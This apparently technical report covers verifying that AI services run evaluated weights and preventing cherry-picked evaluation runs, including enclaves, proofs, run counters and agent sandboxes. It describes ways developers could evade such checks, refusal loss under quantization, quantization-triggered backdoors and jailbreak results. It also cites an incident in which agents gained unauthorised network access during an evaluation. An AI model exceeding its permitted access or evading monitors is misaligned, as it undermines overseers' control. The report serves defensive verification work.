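Suppose the customer has verified that the weights behind commitment 7f3a…c2 refused 960 of the 1,000 prompts. The proof does not show which weights the developer's service will use when one of the customer's users later sends it a request.

Services sometimes run something other than the model they name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which the outputs of 11 did not statistically match the published weights. The cause can also be a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept models from choosing their most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bug was in the serving software, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed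 it.

### A proof with each answer

The strongest available link is for the developer to send a zero-knowledge proof with every answer. To check the proof, the customer needs the commitment, the agreed settings, its own request and the answer. It doesn't need the weights and doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The customer should also include a fresh random number in each request, or the developer could reuse an old answer to the same question along with its proof.

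A full cryptographic proof makes it nearly impossible to swap in a different model. But these proofs usually cover an integer version of the model, so the developer has to serve that version too and pay to generate a proof each time.

Song's spot-checking design works with ordinary floating-point serving, but tolerates changes to just under half the tokens. It should catch a provider that quantizes the whole model, since quantization put about 68% of the computation outside the permitted rounding error in Song's measurements. It can miss a provider that skips the parts of the attention calculation that matter least. On inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly what to skip could avoid 34% to 55% of the computation. Skipping these parts would probably affect refusals very little, because the resulting errors are no larger than ordinary rounding errors.

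### An enclave that serves only the evaluated weights

An enclave can do the same job at close to normal speed. Schnabl and colleagues' inference protocol, for example, shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. The measurement doesn't cover the weights, so besides the usual checks on the attestation, the customer has to confirm that the serving program loads only weights matching a published evaluation claim. The program should include the commitment 7f3a…c2 in the data the hardware signs. The customer then encrypts its request with the enclave's public key and checks the enclave's signature on the answer.

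To check that the served model is the evaluated one, the customer needs the manufacturer's root certificate, the expected measurement and the evaluation claim. The check still can't detect a developer that has stolen an attestation key and serves another model under a forged report. It also protects only the customers who perform it, because a developer could run the enclave for them and a cheaper model for everyone else.

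Some customers buy access through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". These customers could still check the enclave if the reseller forwarded the encrypted messages unchanged. A reseller that swapped the model would have no valid attestation.

*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to govern models in use and finds none adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state.

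### Comparing internal values with a reference copy

In a statistical check, the verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and looks for differences too large to be rounding errors. This requires no cryptographic proofs or special hardware.

This takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them at once. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes about 1% of the original run's computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a three- to fivefold gain in throughput, which would make the figure 20% to 33%. The estimates may differ because servers generate answers much more efficiently when they handle many requests together.

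In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The provider encodes each record's 128 positions and values as a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes.

The verifier recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For 16-bit models, TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

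In tests of TOPLOC on three models, honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Using a different model produced at least 125, and secretly adding a system prompt that told the model to praise tacos produced at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but its thresholds were set using some of the same results, so error rates in practice could be higher.

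The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models was small, and the group expects slight fine-tuning (further training on new examples) to be hard to detect. TOPLOC also can't be used to determine whether the large model generated the text or only processed it. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, run the large one over it once and send a valid fingerprint. This is a serious weakness for a refusal score, because the small model may comply with requests that the evaluated model would refuse.

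### Checking how the model chose each token

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR addresses this by checking the choice of each token. The provider and verifier share a seed. Many serving programs add random noise to each token's score and choose the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise generated from the seed. Suppose the verifier gets 5.1 for "cannot" and 4.9 for "can", but the provider's answer contains "can". Rounding could explain this gap of 0.2, but probably not a gap of 3. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the average from honest runs. In the group's tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

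The shared seed makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures how likely the answer's tokens are under the reference model, but a quantized model passed that test after the group adjusted its temperature.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values. It needs far fewer tokens but, like TOPLOC, can't show which model wrote the text.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. AUC is the chance that a batch from the altered model looks more suspicious than an honest batch, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The last column gives a rescaled AUC that covers only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. The KV cache stores a model's intermediate values for earlier tokens.

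| Change | Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC at up to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 8-bit KV cache | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
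| 8-bit KV cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The number of false alarms depends on which runs the verifier accepts as honest. For this model, one common serving program differed from another about as much as an 8-bit cache did, even though both programs used the original 16-bit weights. The group left that program out of its main comparison.

In November 2025, the group also tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at temperature 0. One service looked close to the 16-bit original, and another matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A failed check therefore shows that something in the configuration differs, but not necessarily the weights.

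At temperature 0, the verifier doesn't need a shared seed. But a provider that expects tests at temperature 0 could use the right model only for requests at that temperature.

Pal and colleagues hide three test tokens in an encrypted prompt and compare the model's scores for them with stored values. With the unmodified model, the scores differed from these values by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale. Quantizing the model to 8 bits produced a difference of at least 3,499, and a single fine-tuning step produced one of at least 471. The method is very sensitive to changes in the model, but it requires the provider to compute on encrypted prompts, which is slow.

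All these methods require the weights, so a closed model's customers can't use them on their own. A neutral host could keep a reference copy in an enclave, which would confirm that the copy's hash matches 7f3a…c2, recompute a random sample of the service's answers and sign the result. The service itself could stay on ordinary servers.

### Tests that use only the answers

Customers can also send chosen prompts and compare the answers with earlier ones from the same model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts. The paper also cites research that found such tests unreliable for detecting subtle model swaps.

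A provider may replace the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test requests needed:

m = ln(1/δ)/(εq)

If a provider diverts 10% of requests to a different model and each diverted request has a 50% chance of revealing the swap, the customer needs about 60 requests to have a 95% chance of catching it. If each diverted request has only a 5% chance of revealing the swap, the customer needs about 600. The test had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and whether it detected quantization depended on the prompts and the model.

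### Why a modified model needs a new claim

Quantizing a model rounds its weights, fine-tuning adjusts them, and merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging. Each of these changes produces a new file with a new hash. The hash doesn't show how large the change was, so the claim of 960 refusals no longer applies, even if the new version behaves almost identically.

An outsider could try to connect the two files by repeating the conversion. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular collections of quantized models and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. For four collections from one publisher, the published descriptions weren't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After adding the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight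 files exactly on one type of processor.

They also needed the publisher's calibration file, which identifies the most important weights for the converter. When they recomputed this file for one model from the same text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights came out differently.

For a closed model, an enclave can do the conversion, as in Schnabl and colleagues' preparation step. It should sign the hashes of the old and new weights, the conversion program and the calibration file. For a merged model, it would sign the hashes of all the source models. For a fine-tuned model, it would also sign the hashes of the training data and settings.

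When an enclave quantizes a model and signs a record of the conversion, the record proves where the new weights came from, but not that the original model's evaluation score still applies to them. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty quantized files, cites attacks in which quantization triggers malicious behaviour. An enclave could convert such a model correctly and sign a truthful record, and the quantized version could still answer prompts that the original refused.

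### How much safety scores change

Ordinary quantization can also change safety scores. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compared 16-bit and quantized models on samples of 300 prompts. At 4 bits, deception rose significantly on one benchmark, and the rate of complying with harmful requests rose on another. *Silent Alarm* (2026), however, cites evidence that compression sometimes makes a model refuse more.

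Quantizing the KV cache can change which requests a model refuses, even though the weights and their hash stay the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured this with 320 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The last two columns show the share of originally refused prompts that the model answered after quantization.

| Model | Refused, 16-bit cache | Refused, 4-bit | Refused, 3-bit | Refusals lost, 4-bit | Refusals lost, 3-bit |
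|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 13.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 5.3% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% |

A model's overall refusal rate can stay similar even when its responses to many individual prompts change. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, yet the model answered a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused. With a 3-bit cache, Llama refused more prompts overall but answered 12% of those it had refused before.

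Fine-tuning can do more damage. *Beyond Training* concludes that it removes safeguards built into the model, although controls on the surrounding platform can remain.

### Changes outside the weights

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a smaller one propose tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. The standard method leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, but "lossy" versions accept more of the proposals to save time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six lossy versions in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. Qwen3-8B alone resisted 89.5% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Their figures imply that it resisted an average of about 74% with lossy decoding, while its accuracy on school maths fell only from 93% to about 90%.

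The first few tokens had the most influence, because they often determine whether the model refuses. When the group applied stricter checks to early tokens, attacks succeeded up to 92.4% less often and the model kept almost all of the speedup. TOPLOC can't detect speculative decoding, and Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested DiFR on it.

The evaluation claim in the running example has no separate fields for the decoding method or the precision of the KV cache. It should have both, unless the hashed serving software fixes them.

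System prompts and filters also need to be the same in the test and the service. If a filter was on during the test but is off in the service, the score may overstate how often users get a refusal. In Song's design, text from other models, such as external classifiers, needs separate commitments.

A router, which decides which model answers each request, creates a similar problem. If it sends some harmful requests to a smaller model, the 960 result doesn't cover those requests. The developer should evaluate the service with the router included, or sign each answer together with the commitment of the model that generated it.

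### How a customer checks the claim

A company that wants to build a product on the model could proceed as follows:

1. **Check the evaluation.** Verify the attestation or proof behind the score of 0.96, using its own copy of the manufacturer's root certificate or the proof system's verification key.
2. **Match the weights.** If the company has the weights file, ask the developer for the random number ρ and recompute the commitment. If it uses the developer's service, get a fresh attestation or a proof with each answer. Either way, the result must be 7f3a…c2.
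3. **Compare the settings.** Go through the number format, KV cache, decoding method, chat template, system prompt, temperature, token limit, tools, filters and router.
4. **Reject the claim if anything differs.** Even an attested conversion from the evaluated weights doesn't make the old score valid for the new version.
5. **Repeat the check.** Ask for a new attestation with each new connection and whenever the developer announces an update.

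Many companies will fail the third step because of their own changes. A company that adds instructions for its product is no longer using the system prompt from the test, and the *RefusalBench* results show how much that can matter. The company should ask for a new run with its own prompt.

Rejecting every mismatch is reasonable even though services change often and some changes are harmless. A mismatch means only that the old score is no longer evidence about this version. Testing the new version is usually easier than showing that the change made no difference, since an enclave can rerun 1,000 prompts on a small model in minutes.

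## Choosing which verified runs to report

Even if a customer is served exactly the weights that were evaluated, the published score may have been lucky. An attestation or a proof shows that a run took place, but not that it was the only one. A developer could run the evaluation 20 times, publish the best result with a valid proof and delete the other 19.

### How much luck adds to a score

Suppose the customer will only buy a model that refuses at least 97% of harmful prompts. The developer's model has a true refusal rate of 96%, meaning the rate it would approach over an unlimited number of similar prompts. Each run uses 1,000 fresh prompts, so the model passes if it fails to refuse 30 or fewer. The chance of exactly j failures is

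C(1000, j) × 0.04ʲ × 0.96¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ

Adding this up for j from 0 to 30 gives a 5.8% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of k independent runs passes is 1 − (1 − 0.058)ᵏ, which is about 70% for 20 runs.

The expected best score follows from the same distribution. Let F(m) be the chance that one run produces at most m refusals. The best of k runs has at most m refusals only if all k runs do, which has a chance of F(m)ᵏ. With n prompts,

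expected best number of refusals = sum of (1 − F(m)ᵏ) for m from 0 to n − 1

| Runs | Chance that at least one passes | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 26% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 45% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 70% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 95% | 97.3% |

For large tests, a simpler formula comes close:

expected best score ≈ p + eₖ × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true rate and eₖ is the average largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 runs, eₖ is 1.87, which gives 97.2%. A test with four times as many prompts would halve the gain.

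### Runs, variants, benchmarks and settings

If the developer keeps rerunning the same weights, the whole gain is luck, and the next run would score 96% on average. The developer needs new prompts or a new seed each time, because a deterministic program gives the same answers when nothing in the claim changes.

Choosing among model variants can bring real improvement. Developers often finish training with several candidates, and the one that refuses most often may well be safer. Its score still overstates its lead, because chance probably raised it.

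A developer that runs ten benchmarks and publishes the best three may report every score accurately and still give a false picture of the model. It can also pick a different variant for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun as saying that the Llama 4 team did this. A customer could detect the switch between variants by requiring the same weight commitment in every result.

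Settings can affect an evaluation's result more than chance does, as Zhang found with 12 wordings of a grader's instructions. An evaluation claim identifies the wording the developer used, but not any others the developer may have tried and dropped.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known evidence of private selection comes from LMArena. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked unreleased models on its main leaderboard from January to March 2025. They found 27 from Meta and 10 from Google, and another 16 from Meta on the vision leaderboard. Developers could see the scores privately and didn't have to publish them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

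In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but the paper's summary of that section gives about 100 points for ten variants. In a small experiment on the real leaderboard, the group also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

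LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 private tests add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer could test several variants, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

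The overlap is real, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that margin of error. The size of the gain is harder to determine, because the simulation let the variants differ in quality, while LMArena's figure seems to include only gains from luck. LMArena considers finding the better variant a benefit of testing, and it does benefit users.

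LMArena has since added a "preliminary" tag for models that developers tested anonymously before release. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the tag was introduced in September 2025 and stays until enough fresh votes come in. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw, but nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it begins. Fresh votes should remove the luck from a leaderboard score over time, but the luck in a single verified evaluation remains unless somebody repeats it.

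### Later evidence

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that, under certain conditions, a developer can improve its chance of ranking first by submitting copies of one model, because each copy is another chance to come first by luck. This is easier when models are closely matched, and when the paper was written, the top model beat the twentieth in only 58% of comparisons.

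The top score on a benchmark can be too high even if nobody hides anything, because whoever comes first has usually been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this effect inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

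There is also evidence against widespread manipulation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates from benchmarks they don't. It found no statistically significant sign that developers were optimising for the reported benchmarks or reporting scores strategically. But it counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so it would probably miss a developer that published the best of several runs.

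### Registering the evaluation in advance

Preregistration means publishing an evaluation's plan before the evaluation starts. In the running example, the developer would publish the weight commitment, the root of the test's Merkle tree, all the settings, the pass mark and the number of runs. The developer also has to specify how the runs combine into one score. If the developer registers 20 runs and reports their average, a model with a true rate of 96% has less than one chance in a billion of reaching 97%.

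Current guidance from ISED Canada asks evaluators to report confidence intervals and conflicts of interest, but not how many runs took place.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones, because cost no longer discourages people from trying again until they like the result. It is responding to some researchers who see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The argument applies to small models in enclaves, where 20 runs of 1,000 prompts could take little more than three hours.

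Experience in medicine suggests that registration alone doesn't make people keep to their plans. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 clinical trials from five leading journals against their registered plans. In 58 of them, they found discrepancies serious enough to send the journal a correction letter. Registration did at least let outsiders find these discrepancies.

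Researchers who preregister AI evaluations also change their plans. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested an autonomous research system under a plan that counted five runs and excluded a pilot. After seeing the results of three of the five, the researchers amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run. They disclosed the change, but a customer would have to decide whether to accept it. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to a registered audit.

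Software can enforce part of a plan. The tool in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) will not start an experiment unless the protocol file matches the latest version in the project's repository. This blocks unrecorded changes, but the researchers can still record a new version and continue. In the same project, one part of the experiment failed four times before the researchers wrote down a stopping rule. When the fifth attempt also failed, they recorded the result as missing.

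An evaluation needs a rule for failed runs from the start, or a developer can blame a bad score on a technical fault and try again. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for testing agents that operate computers, allows up to two replacement runs for each test condition and six for each block of runs. A run can be replaced if, for example, the model's provider rejects the request, but it counts as a failure if the agent runs out of permitted actions. Under this rule, a run's validity is decided before anyone considers its outcome.

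An enclave can also check whether a registered plan is followed. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), the parties lock a list of what each will submit before they upload anything. The enclave signs the list and checks every upload against it. But if the operator starts a second enclave, the parties can lock a second list, and neither enclave has a record of the other.

### Why an enclave can't count its own runs

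The enclaves in Schnabl and colleagues' design have no permanent storage, so they can't keep a record of earlier audits and will sign a twentieth run the same way as the first.

The program could save an encrypted count of runs on the disk, but the operator controls the disk. After the third run, the operator can restore the file from before the first one. That file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the enclave starts counting from zero again. Security researchers call this a rollback attack.

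*Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) describes a very similar problem. Its enclaves draw random numbers, and an operator could keep restarting an enclave until it produced a number the operator liked. One defence makes a restarted enclave wait before it issues any numbers. Another uses a monotonic counter, a number stored in hardware that can only increase.

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) explains how such a counter protects saved data. The program hashes its data together with the counter's value and signs the result. When it reloads the data, it compares the signed value with the counter. An old file contains a lower number, so the program rejects it.

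According to *CRISP* (2024), the built-in counters in Intel's SGX were too slow and restricted to be practical, and those in common security chips wear out. Speed and wear should hardly matter for an evaluation, which needs only one increment per run. A bigger problem is that each counter belongs to one machine. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) shows how an operator can move a program to a second machine whose counter starts from the beginning, then give the program an old file whose number matches the new counter. A developer with 20 servers could also carry out "run 1" on each.

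### Counting from outside

The count therefore has to be kept where the developer can't reset it. *Fidelius* (2018), a system for protecting passwords from a compromised browser, keeps a revision number on a remote server and sends it to the enclave after attestation. An evaluator or a neutral organisation could do the same for evaluation runs. The enclave would request a number before each run and include it in the signed result, so the customer could see that the published score came from run 14.

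A public log could issue the numbers. The developer opens an entry containing everything in the claim except the answers and the result, and the enclave cannot start without a signed receipt for that entry. The developer later closes the entry with a score or an explanation. If it stays open, readers can see that a result may be missing. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave posts to the log only after the audit, so an operator that controls the network could block a bad result without anyone knowing the run had taken place.

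The log should count all of a developer's runs on a given test, not just those under one weight commitment. A developer can change the random number in a hiding commitment to register the same weights under 20 commitments that look unrelated.

If the prompts are secret, the evaluator can count runs by controlling the key that decrypts them:

1. The enclave starts and generates a new key pair.
2. The evaluator checks the attestation, records a new run and encrypts the prompts' key so that only this enclave can read it.
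3. The enclave decrypts the prompts and runs the model once.
4. The enclave sends the result to the evaluator in encrypted form, then shuts down.

A restarted enclave has a different private key and can't read the evaluator's earlier message, so the developer has to ask again for the key that message contained. The evaluator also has to read the program to check that it doesn't use one such key to run the model 20 times and return only the best score.

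A developer that hosts the enclave can still switch it off, but encrypting the result prevents the developer from seeing a low score before doing so. The evaluator can count every released key as a run, whether or not a result arrives. This may penalise an honest developer whose server crashes, because a counter doesn't distinguish a crash from an attack, as *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out. A small reserve of replacements, as in *EnvOS*, would help.

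The Gemini pilot already had most of what this needs, because Trask and colleagues required approvals before each run and an evaluator could count them.

Key release can't limit runs in the same way when the developer uses a zero-knowledge proof, because the developer sees the prompts and can generate answers as often as it likes. But if it has already committed to the weights and settings, and the evaluator's random number fixes the seed, the program can produce only one set of answers, so the developer gains nothing by repeating the run.

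### Correcting for repeated tries

If the customer knows how many runs took place, it can raise the pass mark. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a lucky pass by the number of runs. For an overall chance of 5.8% over 20 runs, the limit for each run is 0.29%. The developer's model would then need at least 977 refusals in one run instead of 970. With that pass mark, a model with a true refusal rate of 96% would pass at least once in 20 runs about 4% of the time.

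This correction is too strict for variants of one model, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 such variants can be equivalent to 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the variants are.

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants there are or how similar they are. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants could exist before a published lead stops being convincing. In one of their examples, if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56, a lead remains convincing with up to 17 hidden variants but not with 27. They also examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next on a public leaderboard, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even assuming there were no hidden variants.

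Xu and colleagues' correction repeatedly draws a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranks the models again on that subset and measures how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. When they chose winners on half of the tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Because it uses only the visible scores, it can't account for undisclosed runs or models.

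Hays and colleagues propose a way to remove the incentive to submit copies. Each developer ranks its own models. If the votes put a model above one that its developer ranked higher, all the models involved get the lowest score among them, so a copy that scores well by chance gains little.

### A developer that practises in private

These counts cover only official runs. A developer can write 1,000 harmful prompts of its own, test 20 variants on its own computers and submit the best variant for a single official run, and the log will correctly show one run.

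How much this helps depends on whether the official prompts are new. Suppose the 20 variants have true refusal rates that average 96%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The variant with the best practice score will score about 97.5% in that run, but its true rate will average only about 96.6%, which is also its expected score on new prompts. An official run on new prompts therefore removes the luck from the practice score and keeps the real improvement, which also benefits the customer.

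When a test is public, the developer can try every variant and setting on the prompts that will count, find a combination that scores 97%, and only then register its plan and open a log entry. If the evaluator supplied a seed later, the answers would be less predictable, but the developer would still have chosen a variant that happened to suit those prompts. The statistical corrections don't help much either, because nobody outside knows how many combinations the developer tried. Yang and Chen's method also excludes variants that a developer has adjusted in response to its scores on the benchmark.

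Researchers can avoid part of this problem by registering a plan before the models exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this in March 2026, fixing its datasets, 11 configurations and exclusion rules, then testing six models released later. This prevented the researchers from fitting their settings to those models. But a developer that knew the datasets could still have tuned its model on them before release.

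Secret prompts give better protection if the evaluator doesn't reuse them too often. Even if the developer sees only a total score after each run, it can keep the changes that raise the score and drop the rest. Private testing on Arena, a public leaderboard, reveals more because Arena shares users' conversations with the developers of unreleased models. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

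*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies keep secret test sets and that evaluators register their sampling and decision rules in advance. When a score decides whether a customer buys a model, the safest arrangement is to draw new prompts after the developer commits to its weights, use them for one official run, and publish the result whatever it is. Even then, the developer can in effect train the model for the test if the practice prompts closely resemble the official ones.

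## Evaluating agents when the environment lies outside the proof

In the running example, the model answers each of the 1,000 prompts once, and the agreed test data contains everything it reads. An agent also reads the results of its own actions, such as the output of a command or the text of a web page. The evaluator can't list these results in advance, and a false one can change the score.

### What a proof covers in a transcript

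Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe an agent as a language model with a set of tools. At each step, the model reads the transcript so far and writes text or tool calls, and the surrounding program adds the tools' results to the transcript. If h₀ is the task, aₜ the action at step t and oₜ the observation that follows, then

aₜ = F(M, hₜ₋₁, s)

oₜ = Env(a₁, …, aₜ)

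hₜ = hₜ₋₁ ‖ aₜ ‖ oₜ

Env stands for everything that responds to the agent. After the last step, the evaluation code computes the score from the whole transcript.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the first equation at every step, meaning that the committed weights chose each action given the history before it. It can also cover the third equation and the scoring. But the proof treats each observation as an input, like a prompt, and would be just as valid if the observation were replaced with any other text. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified.

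Suppose the developer wants to show that its agent can't break into computers. In one task, the agent has to find a secret file on a practice server that the developer runs. The score is 1 if the secret appears in the transcript and 0 otherwise, so the developer hopes for 0.

| Step | Action in an honest run | Result | Action after one false result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the server's services | One web service, version 2.1 | The same | The same |
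| 2 | Looks up version 2.1 | It has a known flaw | The same | The same |
| 3 | Tries the flaw | Access granted | The same | "Access denied" (false) |
| 4 | Lists the files | Finds the secret file | Tries a default password | Wrong password |
| 5 | Opens the file | The secret | Gives up | None |
| Score | | 1 | | 0 |

In the second run, all five proofs verify. Given the input "Access denied", the weights really do produce an attempt to use a default password, and the evaluation code correctly finds no secret in the transcript. If the agent would succeed at 30 of 100 such tasks without tampering, and the developer falsifies one environment response in each of 25 of those 30, the reported success rate falls from 30% to 5%.

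A developer that controls the agent's network connection could cheat by altering web pages before they reach the agent, without controlling the website's server. *WAREX* (2025) describes a tool that alters pages this way to test how well web agents cope with faults. It puts a proxy between the agent and the website, with a separate encrypted connection to each, and the proxy rewrites pages while the site's server runs as usual.

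### Where the observations come from

| Source | Who could falsify an observation | Can it run inside the enclave? |
|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox, an isolated computer for the agent's commands | Its host | Yes |
| Live website | The site's owner, or whoever controls the connection | Only as a copy |
| Another company's model, used as a tool or grader | That company, or whoever controls the connection | Only if the company supplies the weights |
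| Simulated user, usually a language model with a script | Whoever runs the model | Yes, if the weights are available |
| Human tester | The tester, or whoever passes on the messages | No |

If the weights of a simulated user are available, the developer can prove the simulated user's outputs the same way it would prove a grader's. If the simulated user is a model behind another company's service, only that company knows which weights produced the replies. Software can record what human testers typed, but not whether they tried hard. A tester who wants to please the developer could give up early on every attempt to provoke bad behaviour.

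### Putting the whole sandbox in the enclave

If the enclave runs the practice server as well as the model, the attestation covers Env too, and the developer can't change step 3 without changing the measurement. This works for any environment that needs no outside connection.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built a system of this kind for regulators who want to observe an agent before its release. It runs on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and works as follows:

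1. A planner model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects, in order.
2. The system turns the list into a policy. The policy also sets the permitted system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system), the regulations that apply and the conditions for stopping. The enclave signs the policy together with the request.
3. A second model, the executor, carries out the task. A monitor compares each tool call it proposes with the policy and blocks any that differ.
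4. The system records every model call, tool call and decision, and links the records with hashes.
5. The hardware signs the last hash, along with a hash of how the records branch.

The chain of hashes is

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the hash of record i and seqᵢ is its position. If somebody drops, alters or reorders a record, the last hash changes. Each record of a model call includes hashes of the weights, the input and the output, so a verifier can also detect a swapped model.

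Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 40 simulated services, such as Gmail and Slack, with three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters as executors. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. It stopped only 74% of a set of 100 forbidden system calls, because it can't inspect calls that a tool makes internally, but operating-system restrictions stopped the rest. A language model judged compliance with privacy law less reliably. Depending on the executor, it blocked 82% to 100% of illegal disclosures and allowed 90% to 96% of legal ones. Even for this check, the most time-consuming, recording and signing added only 30 to 53 milliseconds to runs that took at least 29 seconds.

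The simulated services returned placeholder responses, so the experiment tested the record and the monitor but not whether a real service's responses would be true. Duddu and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the outside sources the agent reads. They exclude physical attacks, which matters if the developer owns the server. The hardware's signature covers the system-call restrictions only through the policy, so it doesn't show that the system applied them.

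The monitor would also distort a test of what an agent can do. If the agent found a way into the practice server that the planner hadn't listed, the monitor would block it, and the agent would look less capable than it is. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping KNOX's records and switching off the comparison with the plan.

An agent that can run commands may attack the program that records them. Duddu and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents gained unauthorised network access during a model evaluation. The recorder and the scoring code therefore need to be isolated from the agent, even though all three run in the same enclave.

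### Attesting only part of an agent

Developers often build agents on models they reach through another company's service. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests only the guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages and tool calls for harmful content. The system's enclave measures the public guardrail code, then loads the developer's private agent. For each answer, it signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the response.

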